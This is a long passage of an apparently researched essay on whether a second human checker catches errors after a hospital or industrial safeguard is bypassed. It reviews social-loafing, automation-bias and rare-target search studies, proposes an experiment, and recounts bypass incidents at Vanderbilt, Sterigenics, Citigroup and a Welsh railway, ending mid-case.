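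Another group in the 2018 experiments also shared the task but expected feedback on their individual performance afterwards. They checked about as much as people working alone and found a similar number of failures, and their pairs did better than one person. Manzey and two other colleagues had reported a weaker effect in *Human Redundancy as Safety Measure in Automation Monitoring* (2013), where expecting individual feedback reduced the loafing but did not clearly eliminate it.

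The 2018 experiments are unusual because they measured a shared check and failed automation together. But participants had to discover the failures themselves. A colleague who knows that a nurse has overridden the scanner has a clearer reason to check, and may loaf less.

### How much loafing a pair can absorb

If two people each find a share *q* of the errors and their misses are independent, together they find 1 − (1 − *q*)². If each would find 90% alone, the pair does worse than one person working alone only when each person's share falls below about 68%. If each would find 66% alone, that threshold is about 42%.

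A 25% loss like the one in the 2018 experiments cancels the benefit of a second person only if one person alone finds at least about 89% of errors. Below that level, the pair should still find more errors than one person would, unless the two tend to miss the same ones. Loafing is therefore most likely to make a second check worthless when the first check is already good. Cymek and colleagues suggest that people may also be most tempted to loaf in that situation, since one diligent person could do all the checking in their task and participants probably knew it.

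The political scientist Scott Sagan argued more broadly, in a 2004 paper on nuclear security forces, that each additional guard or operator may give the others a reason to relax. According to Cymek and colleagues, he calculated that if each new person reduced individual reliability by about 15%, crews of two or three would still do better than one person, but larger crews would do progressively worse and eventually do worse than a single operator.

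The table reproduces that pattern for people who are 90% reliable when checking alone. It assumes that each added colleague lowers everyone's reliability by 15 percentage points and that their misses are otherwise independent.

| People checking | Reliability of each | Reliability together | Together, without loafing |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 90% | 90% | 90% |
| 2 | 75% | 93.8% | 99% |
| 3 | 60% | 93.6% | 99.9% |
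| 4 | 45% | 90.8% | 99.99% |
| 5 | 30% | 83.2% | 99.999% |

The 15% is an assumption, and the Berlin experiments tested only pairs, so the table is not a forecast for a real crew. It does show that an extra checker can make the result worse if people relax each time someone joins. Under THERP's dependence formulas, an extra checker may add almost nothing but never does harm. The risk from loafing is lower when one colleague is called in after an override than when a prescriber, two pharmacists and two nurses all confirm a chemotherapy dose, especially if each of the five is counting on the others.

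### Checking after someone else

In the control-room experiments, both people worked at the same time. A nurse usually checks a colleague's dose afterwards, and may or may not know the first result. Cymek tested second checks in both cases, using images designed to resemble mammograms. Participants searched for a letter E hidden in visual noise. The letter appeared in only one image in ten. Her experiments did not involve failed automation.

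In the first experiment, neither inspector saw the other's marks. People working alone found 39.8% of the targets, so two independent inspectors should together have found about 64%. The pairs found 70.9%. Cymek found no loafing in either position. Both inspectors searched about as long and as thoroughly as people working alone. The pairs raised more false alarms, an average of 3.0 over 320 images compared with 1.6 for people working alone.

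In the second experiment, the second inspector saw marks that supposedly came from her partner. Cymek had scripted them to be correct for the first three quarters of the session and then to stop, as if a reliable colleague had become tired. Second inspectors spent 7.0 seconds on each image, compared with 8.9 for first inspectors, who knew that somebody would see their work. People working alone spent 7.6 seconds, which was not significantly different from the second inspectors' time, so the times are weak evidence of loafing. When the marks stopped, the pairs still found about 67% of the targets.

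Seeing the marks had a clearer effect on false alarms. Second inspectors raised 0.4 false alarms on average, compared with 1.6 for people working alone. The reduction may be useful in a screening clinic, where false alarms are expensive. After an override, however, a colleague who has seen the first nurse's answer could be less willing to question it.

Loafing was much stronger in a 2022 study by Cymek and Manzey, in which participants checked the quality of chemicals while doing two other tasks. Those who received the ratings of a very reliable partner checked substantially less. They did not put the effort they saved into the task they alone were responsible for. When the ratings were hidden, nobody loafed. Cymek also describes a 1997 experiment in which people reviewed a document after someone else. They spent less time and missed more errors if the first reader had been highly reliable,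 but not if the first reader had been less reliable.

These results give hospitals a reason besides confirmation bias to prefer independent checks to primed ones, because hearing a trusted colleague's answer can persuade a nurse that there is little left to find. The risk is probably greater for a nurse who has other patients to look after. But pairs in the 2022 and 2024 experiments found more than people working alone, whether or not the second person had the first person's results.

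### Nurses checking alone and in pairs

Westbrook's argument against mandatory checks rests partly on a randomised simulation trial her group published in March 2026. Eighty-two nurses from two children's hospitals took part in 41 two-hour simulations, with two nurses in each. Both nurses did single checks and independent double checks, and the researchers randomised the order and the sets of medicines. The nurses gave 1,160 doses, with 640 chances to detect a planted error. No automated safeguard failed, so the trial tested only second checks.

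| | Errors found alone | Errors found with an independent double check | Expected from two independent nurses |
|---|---|---|---|
| All nurses | 66.3% | 77.7% | 88.6% |
| Experienced nurses | 63.2% | 82.5% | 86.5% |
| Nurses with under five years' experience | 73.0% | 67.0% | 92.7% |

The last column applies the formula above to the rate for nurses checking alone. For the two subgroups, the calculation assumes that both nurses had similar experience. The 77.7% appears to be what the two nurses caught between them, because the researchers analysed the first checker's own performance separately.

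After adjustment, double-checking increased the number of errors found by 11%, with a plausible range of 1% to 21%. The gain came from experienced nurses, whose detection rate rose by 26% after adjustment. The rate fell among early-career nurses, but by little enough to be due to chance. The plausible ranges for the two groups barely touch, which suggests that the check helped experienced nurses more. Double-checking also added about five minutes per set of medicines, with a plausible range of two to eight.

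Westbrook writes that nurses were 10% less likely to detect errors "when working in pairs than when checking alone". The researchers assessed loafing by comparing nurses who checked alone with nurses acting as the first of two checkers, so the 10% seems to leave out whatever the second nurse found. This figure and the higher detection rate for double checks can therefore both be right.

The loss was much larger among early-career nurses. They found 26% more errors alone than as first checkers, which implies that their detection rate dropped from 73% to about 58% when they knew a colleague would check after them. A second nurse would have to catch more than a third of the remaining errors, roughly 42% of the total, for the pair to match one early-career nurse working alone. If the pairs' 67% detection rate is counted in the same way, the second nurse caught only about a fifth of those errors.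 These are rough calculations from adjusted figures, and some pairs may have combined a junior nurse with a senior one.

A rule that requires a second check after an override could also make the nurse who presses the button less careful when she draws up the dose, because somebody else will look at it. The earlier worked example assumed that the same 20 errors reach the colleague whatever the rule is, so it may overstate the benefit of the second check.

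### Why the pairs found fewer errors than expected

The pairs of nurses found about 11 percentage points fewer errors than two independent checkers would have. If both nurses loafed by the 10% that Westbrook reports, each would find about 60% of the errors, and together they would find about 84%. Loafing would then explain a little under half of the gap.

Differences in how easy the errors were to find could explain the rest, or even all of it. Suppose every nurse found the most obvious half of the planted errors and had a 32.6% chance of finding each of the others. A nurse working alone would find 66.3%, as in the trial. Two nurses working separately and at full effort would find 77.3%, almost exactly the observed rate, because the second nurse could add only errors from the less obvious half.

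Real errors do vary in difficulty, though less neatly than this. *Opioid Room of Horrors* describes a simulation in which 95% of participants drew up the correct volume of an opioid, but only 55% identified a documented allergy and 60% noticed that the patient's wristband did not match the electronic record. Physicians were more likely to identify the allergy, while nurses and healthcare assistants were more careful about expiry dates. A nurse and a doctor may therefore miss fewer of the same errors than two nurses would. Participants also performed a median of only one of the seven steps in a proper double check, so some second checks add little because people skip most of the steps.

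A nurse may also notice a problem and say nothing, particularly if her colleague is more senior. That would lower the pair's detection rate even if neither nurse checked less carefully.

None of this explains why early-career nurses did worse as first checkers than alone, because that comparison covers only the errors each nurse found, not whether partners missed the same ones. Loafing is the most likely explanation, though the researchers inferred it from errors found rather than measuring effort directly. A colleague waiting nearby or an unfamiliar procedure could also have distracted a junior nurse. The Berlin researchers could rule out more of these explanations because they counted the readings each person opened.

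Cymek's blind inspectors did not loaf in an arrangement similar to an independent double check. But they were strangers of equal skill who could not talk, whereas nurses in a hospital know which colleague is more experienced. A junior nurse may reasonably expect a senior one to catch whatever she misses. If so, keeping their answers separate is not enough to prevent loafing, because the junior nurse still knows who will check after her.

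### Students at a screen and nurses in a simulation

For a hospital deciding whether to require a second check, the nursing trial should count for more than the Berlin control-room experiments. Its participants did a version of their real job, and the trial measured the errors they found. The Berlin participants did an unfamiliar task in short sessions, with little at stake. Those experiments are better evidence about why a pair may fall short, and they are the only studies in this group that include automation failures.

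Both kinds of study may understate loafing on a normal shift, because people tend to make an effort when they know researchers are watching. Cymek told Robohub that the laboratory setting was the main limitation of her group's later work with robots, and that the group needed to test skilled workers in their real workplaces. The group expected motivation to fall more in long, routine shifts with little monitoring or feedback.

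The nursing trial was also artificial because it had more than one planted error for every two doses. A nurse who keeps finding mistakes has good reason to keep looking, but on a ward where most doses are correct, she and the colleague who checks her work may both stop expecting to find any.

An override could instead make people check more carefully, because it is unusual and the danger to the patient is obvious. It also removes the machine's check, and people can loaf when they share work with a machine. In *Lean back or lean in?* (2023), participants inspected circuit boards for defects, and Gizmodo reports that they spotted fewer when they believed a competent robot had already checked the boards. A colleague who hears that neither the scanner nor a pharmacist has checked a dose might therefore try harder than usual. None of these studies tested that, and a hurried colleague could still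 assume that the first nurse had been careful.

### Feedback to each checker

The Berlin experiments suggest a simple remedy: telling each person that someone will assess her own checking. Participants in 2018 expected feedback only after the session, so they could not have learned from it while they worked, but expecting it was enough to restore their effort. It is unclear whether this effect would last for months, or whether staff would keep believing in the assessment if they rarely heard the results.

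No published trial appears to have tested whether individual feedback helps nurses catch more errors in real double checks, either in routine work or when an automated safeguard is bypassed. Zhao and colleagues review strategies for getting nurses to follow double-checking rules, but a nurse can follow the rules and still miss an error.

A hospital could try feedback using the records proposed earlier for measuring dependence. In those records, each nurse enters the dose she calculated herself, and a pharmacist later works out the correct one. The pharmacist could then tell each nurse whether her calculation was right.

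Real errors may be too rare for feedback to work quickly. One hospital unit recorded 63 apparently justified overrides in a month. At the 2% error rate in the worked example, about one of those would contain an error, so a nurse might wait years for useful feedback on the errors she misses. Airport security has the same problem and deals with it by inserting fake weapons into X-ray images of real bags. Planting a wrong dose at the bedside would be dangerous, so a hospital would have to use simulated overrides and give each nurse her own results.

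## Does the reviewer notice that the safeguard is gone?

A nurse who checks a colleague's dose may be relying on the scanner as well as on the colleague. If she doesn't know the scanner is off, she may take the lack of an alert to mean that nothing is wrong. Psychologists call this automation bias. In *Automation bias*, a 1998 study of airline pilots, Mosier, Skitka and colleagues defined it as using automated cues in place of "vigilant information seeking and processing".

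The bias produces two kinds of error. In an omission error, a person misses a problem because the aid did not report it. For example, a pilot does not notice the aircraft drifting from its altitude because no alert sounded. In a commission error, a person follows a wrong automated instruction even though other information contradicts it, as when a pilot shuts down a healthy engine because a computer reports a fire.

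*What is Wrong With Automation Bias?* (Jovchevski, Buijsman and Neerincx, 2026) limits the term "automation bias" to cases where the person had access to evidence that the aid was wrong. A nurse who approves an unsafe dose because she cannot open the patient's record is uninformed rather than biased, and telling her that the safeguard is off will not help much.

### Monitoring with and without an aid

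Linda Skitka, a psychologist at the University of Illinois at Chicago, tested automation bias in experiments for NASA. Skitka's *Automation* (1998) describes one in which 80 students did a simplified flying task. Each student kept a symbol on a moving target with a joystick, pressed a button when the aircraft passed a marker on a map, and watched four gauges for dangerous readings. Half also had an automated aid that announced these events and told them how to respond. The researchers told this group that the aid could miss events or give wrong advice, but that the gauges and the map were always right.

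The students dealt with 100 events over eight trials. Some had an automated aid, which reported 88 events correctly, missed six and gave a wrong instruction for the other six. The students worked alone, so the experiment did not measure checks by a second person.

| | With the aid | Never had the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Missed, of the 6 events the aid did not report | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Wrong instructions followed, of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | Does not apply |
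| Correct responses to the other 88 events | 83.03 (94%) | 71.85 (82%) |
| Correct responses to all 100 events | 88.67 | 83.68 |

The NASA report's discussion gives students with the aid 65% accuracy on the six unreported events, but they missed an average of 2.44, which means they caught 59%. The report's totals support the lower figure, because the 83.03 correct responses, 3.56 unreported events caught and 2.08 wrong instructions resisted add up to its overall score of 88.67. Skitka, Mosier and Burdick published the experiment in a journal as *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999). Aviation Today's *Safety in Avionics Blindly Following the Computer* (2000) summarises that version as 41% missed with the aid, which matches the 59% caught, and 3% without. The 65% may have come from the wrong instructions, which students followed 65% of the time.

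The aid was still useful, since students who had it did better over all 100 events. The 3% makes the unaided students look more accurate than they were, because Skitka counted any response to an unreported event as noticing it, even if the student pressed the wrong button. But Skitka scored omissions the same way for both groups, so the scoring does not explain the gap between them.

Students missed these events even though they underestimated the aid's reliability. On average, they estimated that it reported 81% of events, when it reported 94%. A general belief that a safeguard is unreliable therefore does not seem to be enough to keep people watching. Students who thought the aid gave wrong instructions more often made fewer errors, but they may have formed that opinion by catching the wrong instructions.

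When a safeguard fails silently, the reviewer is in much the same position as the students with the aid. She may miss more than they did if nobody has warned her that the safeguard could fail. However, the students' aid kept announcing other events, whereas a device that normally gives several prompts an hour and then stops completely may be noticed. If a safeguard blocks only one action in 1,000, its silence gives no clue, because people see nothing unusual on most days whether it is working or not.

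### Adding a second person

Skitka then tested whether a second person would help. The experiment combined a shared check with failing automation, but everyone had the aid and had to discover its failures. Of the 144 students, 48 worked alone and 96 worked in pairs. In each pair, the "pilot" steered and pressed all the buttons, while the "co-pilot" helped monitor and worked on multiplication problems.

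On average, students missed 1.85 of six unreported events and followed 3.25 of six wrong instructions. Pairs and individuals did not differ significantly on either measure. If each student in a pair had missed 31% of the unreported events independently, both would have missed only about 10% of them, or 0.6 of the six.

The co-pilots were not ideal checkers. They had sums to do, and a co-pilot who noticed something had to tell the pilot, because only the pilot could respond. They may also have put in less effort because they shared the task. A nurse who stops her own work to check one dose is in a better position to notice a problem. Even so, the result is strong evidence against assuming that a second person will notice a silent failure just by being there.

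The researchers also varied what they taught the students beforehand. They told one group that it could verify the aid's instructions against the gauges and map, and told another group that it had to. They taught a third group about omission and commission errors and how to avoid them. Half of all participants also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction from the aid.

| Training | Wrong instructions followed, of 6 |
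|---|---|
| You can verify | 3.84 |
| You must verify | 3.31 |
| Explanation of automation bias, and you must verify | 2.59 |

Only the explanation of automation bias made a significant difference, and it reduced only commission errors. *Automation bias and errors* (Skitka, 2000), the journal version, reports the same pattern. The "Verify" prompt could hardly have reduced omission errors, because it appeared only with an instruction, and the aid gave none when it missed an event. The training is a better test of whether omission errors can be reduced, because students were told to watch the gauges even when the aid gave no instruction. They still missed about as many events as everyone else.

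One likely reason is that a wrong instruction gives a person a particular moment to check, while an unreported event requires them to watch constantly. An override is closer to a wrong instruction. When a nurse asks a colleague to check a dose, the colleague knows when to look and what to check, so training about automation bias may help the colleague more than it helped students notice unreported events.

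### The same errors among pilots

NASA ran a parallel study with professional pilots in two-person crews. According to Skitka, automation bias was still a problem in these crews. The study had no pilots flying alone for comparison, so it cannot show how much the second pilot contributed.

Other simulations suggest that professional knowledge offers weak protection. Aviation Today describes simulated flights from Los Angeles to San Francisco in which the warning system falsely reported an engine fire. Before the flight, researchers reminded the pilots that five other indicators could confirm a fire. Nearly all the pilots shut down the engine anyway, although they later said on a questionnaire that the warning alone was not enough to diagnose a fire.

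Jovchevski and colleagues summarise an earlier simulation by Mosier and others in which 75% of pilots shut down the wrong engine when an automated checklist told them to, compared with 25% of pilots using a traditional checklist. Jovchevski and colleagues also note that experienced pilots made more omission errors than inexperienced ones in Mosier's 1998 study. A hospital therefore should not assume that a senior colleague will notice when a safeguard has silently failed.

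These failures can have different causes. Jovchevski and colleagues distinguish weak automation bias, in which people never look at the contrary evidence, from a strong form, in which they see it and still defer to the machine. An announced bypass should remove both, since the reviewer no longer has an automated verdict to accept. But Alberdi and colleagues (2009) warn that the term "over-reliance" can misrepresent why people miss what an alerting system misses, and that training and new procedures do not address every cause. For example, a nurse can still misread a blurred label when she knows the scanner is off.

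### When people can see that the aid has gone

Skitka's unaided students missed only 3% of the critical events, but they had trained without an aid and used their own method of watching the screen throughout. A reviewer working under an announced bypass has usually learned the job with the safeguard in place and has to change her method at once, so the students' result may not apply to her.

The experiment in *Complacency and Automation Bias in the Use of Imperfect Automation* (Wickens, Clegg and colleagues, 2015) is closer to a bypass. Participants ran a simulated process-control system and diagnosed its faults. Some had an aid that worked perfectly for several trials, then without warning gave wrong advice to one group and no advice to another. A control group never had the aid.

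Wrong advice reduced accuracy much more than missing advice did. People whose aid disappeared took longer to diagnose the fault and were somewhat less accurate, which Wickens and colleagues interpret as a sign of complacency. The experiment tested individuals, so it does not show whether a second person would have made up for the lost speed and accuracy.

In the later experiment, the people who lost the aid could presumably see that it had given them no advice, as a nurse can see that a scanner isn't working. In Skitka's task, the aid's silence could also mean that nothing was happening. This may be why losing the aid did less damage in the later experiment, although the tasks were too different to compare directly.

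If the same holds in practice, staff who find a safeguard giving wrong advice may be safer turning it off openly than leaving it on and trying to allow for its mistakes. This does not apply to a safeguard that is usually right. Skitka's students did better with an imperfect aid than without one, even after counting the errors it caused.

If the nurse doesn't tell the colleague about the bypass, the colleague is no better off than if the safeguard had failed silently, even though the nurse could have corrected her in one sentence.

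A nurse who says "the scanner did not read this vial" names the missing check and the item it would have covered. That is more specific than the warnings in Skitka's experiments, which told students before they started that the aid might fail at some point. It is reasonable to expect the nurse's message to work better, but neither Skitka nor Wickens tested such a message.

### Loss of practice

Even a reviewer who knows which check is missing may no longer be good at doing it. Wickens (2021), in *What lumberjacks have to do with human-automation interaction*, compares automation to a tree, since taller trees do more damage when they fall. The more of a task the automation does when it works, the worse people tend to perform when it fails.

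There are two reasons to expect this after a bypass. People may have lost track of the current situation, such as which drugs a patient has already had, because the computer was tracking it for them. They may also have lost the skill itself. A colleague who has time can catch up on the situation by reading the patient's record, but that won't restore a lost skill.

How much practice a hospital nurse loses depends on the check. She reads drug names on every shift, so she should still be able to compare a vial with an order. But if a pharmacist and a computer normally look for unsafe doses and interactions, she may rarely do so herself. The unit described earlier recorded 63 apparently justified overrides in a month. If 30 nurses shared the checks equally, each would do about two a month, and they would rarely involve the same drug.

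Aviation Today suggests that a pilot who sometimes switches off the computer to practise will also be better at monitoring it. This is an argument rather than an experimental result. A hospital could not safely switch off its scanners for practice, but it could use the simulated overrides suggested earlier and have nurses find the patient's weight, work out the dose and look up interactions without the usual alerts. That would also show how long the check takes people who seldom do it. If nurses need ten minutes to do it accurately but an emergency allows only two, the hospital needs to simplify the check, for instance by printing the maximum dose for each weight on a card kept with the drug.

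### Errors that reviewers rarely see

Reviewers can also miss errors because they rarely see any. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005), in *Rare targets are often missed in visual search*, compared how well people found common and rare targets in an artificial baggage-screening task. Chen and Howe (2016), in *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols*, report that people missed about four times as large a share of targets when 1% of images contained one as when 50% did. Later experiments found similar effects, and Kunar, Rich and Wolfe put the usual miss rate at 30% to 40% when targets appear in 1% or 2% of trials. These experiments involved no failed automation, and most tested one person at a time.

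The effect also occurs among experts. In *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It* (Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe, 2013), mammogram readers assessed the same cancers at two rates of occurrence. They missed 30% in their clinic, where cancer is rare, and 12% in a set where it was common, according to the summary in *Even expert mammographers can miss breast cancer cases*.

Kunar and colleagues list several causes of missed targets. People may stop searching too soon, demand stronger evidence before reporting a target, or press the usual button by mistake. Fleck and Mitroff (2007) found that many misses were hasty button presses, which people could correct when given the chance. Chen and Howe note that giving people this chance does not work in more difficult searches.

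In the earlier worked example, 2 errors remain among 982 actions when the safeguard is on, so about 0.2% of the actions the reviewer sees contain an error. With the safeguard off, the rate is 2%, still within the range where people in the laboratory missed about a third of their targets. A reviewer who has spent months at the lower rate may also keep expecting almost no errors.

If the safeguard fails silently, the nurse has no reason to change her expectation that errors are rare until she has found several. An announcement could change it immediately, but perhaps not completely. *Self-Generated Expectations of Hazard Prevalence Affect Virtual Search and Rescue* (2026) notes that expectations people form from experience affect visual search differently from those they receive as instructions. A nurse may accept that errors are more likely today and still search at the speed she got used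 to over months of correct doses.

Searching luggage is only partly comparable to checking a vial, because a luggage searcher has to find an object among clutter, whereas a nurse knows where the drug's name is printed. She is less likely to give up the search early, but she may glance at the name and misread it as the one she expects. Rare-target experiments are more relevant to reviewing long records or lists of actions than to reading one label.

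### Whether another searcher finds what the first one missed

The evidence on pairs of searchers conflicts. Chen and Howe report that in a 2007 study of rare targets by Wolfe and others, pairs of searchers missed at least as many targets as the better searcher did alone. If one missed a target, the other tended to miss it too. However, *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the two searchers in that study as working together, so the result may be weak evidence about independent double checks.

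More recent work is more favourable. *In simple but challenging search tasks, most errors are stochastic* (Wolfe, Hulleman and colleagues, 2024) reports an experiment in which people searched for a T among many Ls and saw each display twice without knowing it would return. If misses were random, the chance of missing the T both times would be the product of the two miss rates, as with two independent checkers. If something about the display caused the miss, people would miss the T again.

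Most misses were random. People missed 22% of the Ts that stood apart from other letters and 31% of those in a crowded cluster. On a scale from 0 (purely random misses) to 1 (misses that always recur), the average was 0.20 for the isolated Ts and 0.30 for the crowded ones. When the miss rate is the same both times, this measure equals THERP's degree of dependence, and both averages fall between THERP's moderate and high levels.

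| Position of the T | Missed once | Missed twice, if purely random | Missed twice, at the measured dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apart from other letters | 22% | 5% | 8% |
| In a cluster | 31% | 10% | 16% |

By this calculation, a second search would find about half or more of what the first one missed. But the same person did both searches, and a different person may be less likely to miss the same things, so a second reviewer may find more. Half of the displays also contained a target. If errors are rare, both people may stop searching early, and the second may find less.

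Misses also depend on what people are searching for. Li, Hulleman and Wolfe (2024), in *Errors in visual search*, found that misses were almost entirely random when the letters were clear, but that people tended to miss the faint ones repeatedly when the letters varied in contrast and the background was mottled. *Deterministic miss errors in visual search are due to the target* traces repeated misses to the camouflaged item itself, not to the scene around it. Faint print is therefore like the misleading labels discussed earlier, and the hospital should replace the label or improve the lighting instead of relying on a second nurse.

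Chen and Howe tried an alternative to a second searcher. In one arrangement, two people searched every image independently, and another person settled their disagreements. In the other, one person searched each image, but the researchers added images with known targets, which raised the share of images containing a target from 4% to 44%. The searchers knew about the added images and received feedback on them.

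Searchers who saw the extra targets reported more real targets, but in the more realistic version of the task they also raised more false alarms. Chen and Howe found no convincing evidence that the searchers had become better at telling targets from harmless objects, and advised against a clinical trial. Each experiment had only seven pairs, so a modest benefit could have been missed. After an override, making reviewers more willing to object may still be useful, because rechecking a correct dose takes only a few minutes, though that delay matters if the patient needs the drug immediately.

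### An experiment on announced and silent loss

To measure the effect of announcing that a safeguard is off, researchers need to separate three things that change when it is switched off: whether people know it is off, whether they are used to working without it, and how many errors they face. They could give every participant the same task and the same errors, but one of four different histories.

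| Group | Before the test | During the test |
|---|---|---|
| Never aided | Works without the safeguard | No safeguard, as before |
| Silent failure | Works with the safeguard | Safeguard stops, but the display looks normal |
| Announced bypass | Works with the safeguard | Researchers say that it is off |
| Announced bypass after practice | Works with the safeguard, then practises without it | Researchers say that it is off |

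The difference between the silent and announced groups would measure the effect of the announcement. If people in the announced group still missed more errors than those who had never had the safeguard, that difference would measure what they had lost by depending on it. The group with extra practice would show how much of that loss training can recover. Researchers should count false alarms in every group, because people who hear that a safeguard is off might simply object more often.

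The spread of scores in Skitka's first experiment suggests that about 36 people per group would be enough to reliably detect a difference of one missed error in six. If errors occurred in 2% of actions, as in the worked example, each person would have to review 300 actions to encounter six errors. The researchers could then repeat each condition with a second checker. They could also add pairs in which only the person doing the work knows that the safeguard is off, to measure the harm of not telling the checker about the bypass.

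## What happened in real bypasses

Accident investigators sometimes record how a second person behaved when a safeguard was really off, which few experiments have tested. Four cases from 2004 to 2024 involve a hospital, a sterilisation plant, a bank and a railway. Each is a single event, so none shows how often a second check works.

### A paralysing drug at Vanderbilt

On 26 December 2017, a 75-year-old woman was waiting for a PET scan at Vanderbilt University Medical Center in Nashville. She had come in with a brain bleed and had recovered enough to leave intensive care. She was claustrophobic, so a doctor ordered the sedative Versed. A nurse instead gave her vecuronium, which paralyses the muscles used for breathing, and she died early the next morning. Federal inspectors reconstructed the events ten months later in the *Statement of Deficiencies and Plan of Correction* (2018) from CMS,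 the US agency that runs the Medicare insurance programme.

Two automated safeguards were missing. The first was the dispensing cabinet's link to the pharmacy. A pharmacist approved the Versed order at 2:49 p.m., but the nurse could not find the drug in the patient's profile. At 2:59 she used the override, typed "VE" and chose the first drug on the list. The cabinet searched generic names by default, and Versed is a brand name for midazolam. The second was bar-code scanning, which the hospital had not yet introduced in radiology.

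The pharmacist's review had worked, because the order was correct. The nurse's override let the cabinet dispense drugs that were not on that order. If a colleague had asked whether a pharmacist had approved the sedative, the truthful answer would have been yes.

The nurse knew she had used the override, and the cabinet had displayed a warning that overrides were for urgent orders. The new nurse she was training may have seen this, but the two were talking about another task. Nothing suggests that the radiology staff knew about the override.

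Nobody was assigned to check the drug. Hospital policy called for an independent double check of certain high-alert drugs when the computer prompted for a second signature. *Safety Enhancements Every Hospital Must Consider*, an article in the patient-safety publication PSQH, reports that the hospital had no specific precautions for removing a paralysing drug by override. A radiology technician was present at the injection. The vial's red top was marked "WARNING: PARALYZING AGENT", but the nurse had put the vial in a bag she had labelled "PET scan, Versed 1-2 mg", so anyone who read only the bag would have thought the drug was correct.

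Radiology staff did raise one concern. Their own nurses had declined to give the sedative because the patient would need monitoring. According to the technician, the patient's regular nurse replied that monitoring was not needed. The nurse who gave the injection then left, and the patient waited alone in a room with a camera. The technicians could see that her eyes were closed and thought this was because of the light, but the picture was not sharp enough to show whether she was breathing.

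A hospital transporter found the patient unresponsive, and the emergency call went out at 3:29, half an hour after the override. A team restarted her heart without knowing about the vecuronium. The nurse then handed the bag to the patient's regular nurse, who looked at the vial within about 15 minutes and realised it was not Versed.

The regular nurse found the error by reading the vial, even though the writing on the bag was wrong. This suggests that a check before the injection could have worked, as it did for the wrong vial in Douglass's trial. But the nurse also knew that the patient's heart had stopped soon after an injection, which is a strong reason to read a label carefully. A colleague glancing at the bag before a routine scan would not have had that reason.

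The hospital later removed vecuronium from its override list. It kept rocuronium, another paralysing drug, on the list because staff may need it immediately in an emergency.

### A supervisor's approval at Sterigenics

Two technicians at a Sterigenics plant in Ontario, California, consulted a second person before a bypass. The plant sterilised medical products in sealed chambers filled with ethylene oxide, a gas that can explode when it makes up as little as 2.6% of the air. According to *Sterigenics* (2006), a report by the CSB, the US board that investigates chemical accidents, a computer made the chambers safe to open. It pumped out part of the gas, then ran "gas washes", repeatedly adding nitrogen and pumping the mixture out. Operators then opened the door about six inches, which also opened a vent leading to a pollution-control device with an open flame.

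The safeguard was the computer's fixed sequence. Operators could abort a cycle with a button, but the computer would still run the gas washes. Any other change required a manager's password. On 19 August 2004, the technicians were looking for a fault in an empty chamber and had just run a test with 125 pounds of gas. They were eager to put the chamber back into service, so they asked the maintenance supervisor whether they could skip the washes. He agreed and told one of them the password.

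This was an announced bypass, since the supervisor knew exactly which step they were skipping. But he and the technicians believed that the washes only removed gas absorbed by the products, so with no products in the chamber, there was nothing left to wash out. In fact, the first evacuation removed only 55% to 60% of the gas. If 40% of the 125 pounds remained, the chamber still held 50 pounds, the amount CSB gives in its account of the explosion. CSB estimates that the chamber contained about 18% ethylene oxide, far above the explosive limit.

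The supervisor had no instrument that could have shown him his mistake. The chamber's sensors measured pressure, which does not show how much of the remaining gas is explosive. Some of Sterigenics' other chambers had a device that could measure this, but this one did not.

Minutes after the technician entered the password and skipped the washes, someone opened the door. Gas alarms sounded nearby, but there was no time to evacuate or shut off the flame. The gas ignited and the flame travelled back through the duct to the chamber, which exploded. Flying glass injured four people in the control room. Three to seven people normally worked in the sterilisation area, but nobody was there at the time.

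CSB's investigators interviewed ten employees and found that only managers and senior engineers understood why an empty chamber needed gas washes. Asking another technician would therefore probably have produced the same answer, but calling an engineer could have prevented the explosion. The company had explained the danger in a 1997 training session, but the supervisor joined later and never received that training. Senior managers assumed he knew enough to use the password without further supervision.

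These interviews are better evidence of a shared belief than Grissinger's count of alert overrides, because the investigators asked people what they had thought. They also show a limit to the earlier suggestion that a nurse explain an override only after her colleague has checked the dose. Waiting could stop one person from persuading another, but the supervisor probably already shared the technicians' mistake.

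The plant's written hazard analysis would not have helped him either. In 1993 the plant's previous owner considered what would happen if a door opened with gas inside. It recorded "no effect" because the automated controls would prevent harm, but using the password bypassed those controls.

### Citigroup's 81 trillion dollars

At Citigroup, the second person's job was to check the transaction. The main account is *Citigroup erroneously credited client account with $81tn in ‘near miss’* (Gandel and Franklin, 2025), which is based on an internal description of the event and conversations with people familiar with it. In March 2024, a screening system stopped four payments totalling $280 to a customer's account in Brazil because they might have violated sanctions. The bank soon cleared them, but they remained stuck in its system. The technology team told a payments employee to enter them by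 hand on a rarely used backup screen.

The sanctions check had therefore worked, and staff bypassed only the normal payment route. It is unclear whether that route would have blocked the mistake that followed. The backup screen pre-filled the amount with 15 zeros, which the employee was supposed to delete but did not. The bank credited the account with $81 trillion, about 290 billion times the intended amount.

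The technology team and the employee knew they were using the backup screen. Gandel and Franklin do not report whether the second official knew this or what that official could see. If the official's screen showed the full amount, the official missed a sum that Lake (2025), in *Citigroup’s $81 trillion mistake is a warning*, puts at more than 1.5 times the combined value of every company in the S&P 500. If it showed only the customer's name and the original request, checking more carefully might not have revealed the error.

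The official missed the error, and the bank processed the credit at the start of the next business day. The payments had been waiting for weeks, so there is no sign of the kind of emergency that makes it hard to do a check after a hospital override.

A third employee caught the error 90 minutes after the credit was posted, after noticing a problem it had caused in the bank's account balances. Citigroup reversed the credit several hours later, and no money left the bank. Citigroup told Lake that a payment of this size could not have gone through and that other controls would have stopped any funds from leaving. If so, the bank still had safeguards in place after the second official's check.

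An earlier mistake at a Citigroup trading company shows the difference between a warning and a hard stop. In May 2022, a trader who meant to sell shares worth $58 million created an order for $444 billion. According to the British financial regulator, FCA (2024), a pop-up listed 711 warnings but showed only the first 18 lines without scrolling. The trader overrode every warning that staff could override. Two blocks that nobody could override stopped $248 billion, or 56% of the order. The financial news site FIN (2024) reports that the company sold $1.4 billion of shares before the trader cancelled the rest.

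### Missing speed limits on a Welsh railway

Official accounts of an assigned reviewer catching a dangerous bypass in time are hard to find. The closest case is a failure on the Cambrian lines in Wales, where a train driver noticed the problem without having been asked to check, and no accident followed.

On the Cambrian Coast line, a computer sends the permitted speed to a display in the driver's cab. This speed should take account of temporary restrictions, some of which slow trains near level crossings so that people have enough warning to get across. On the evening of 19 October 2017, the signalling computer restarted automatically and did not load the restrictions. *Loss of safety critical signalling data on the Cambrian Coast line* reports that a screen nevertheless showed them as loaded.

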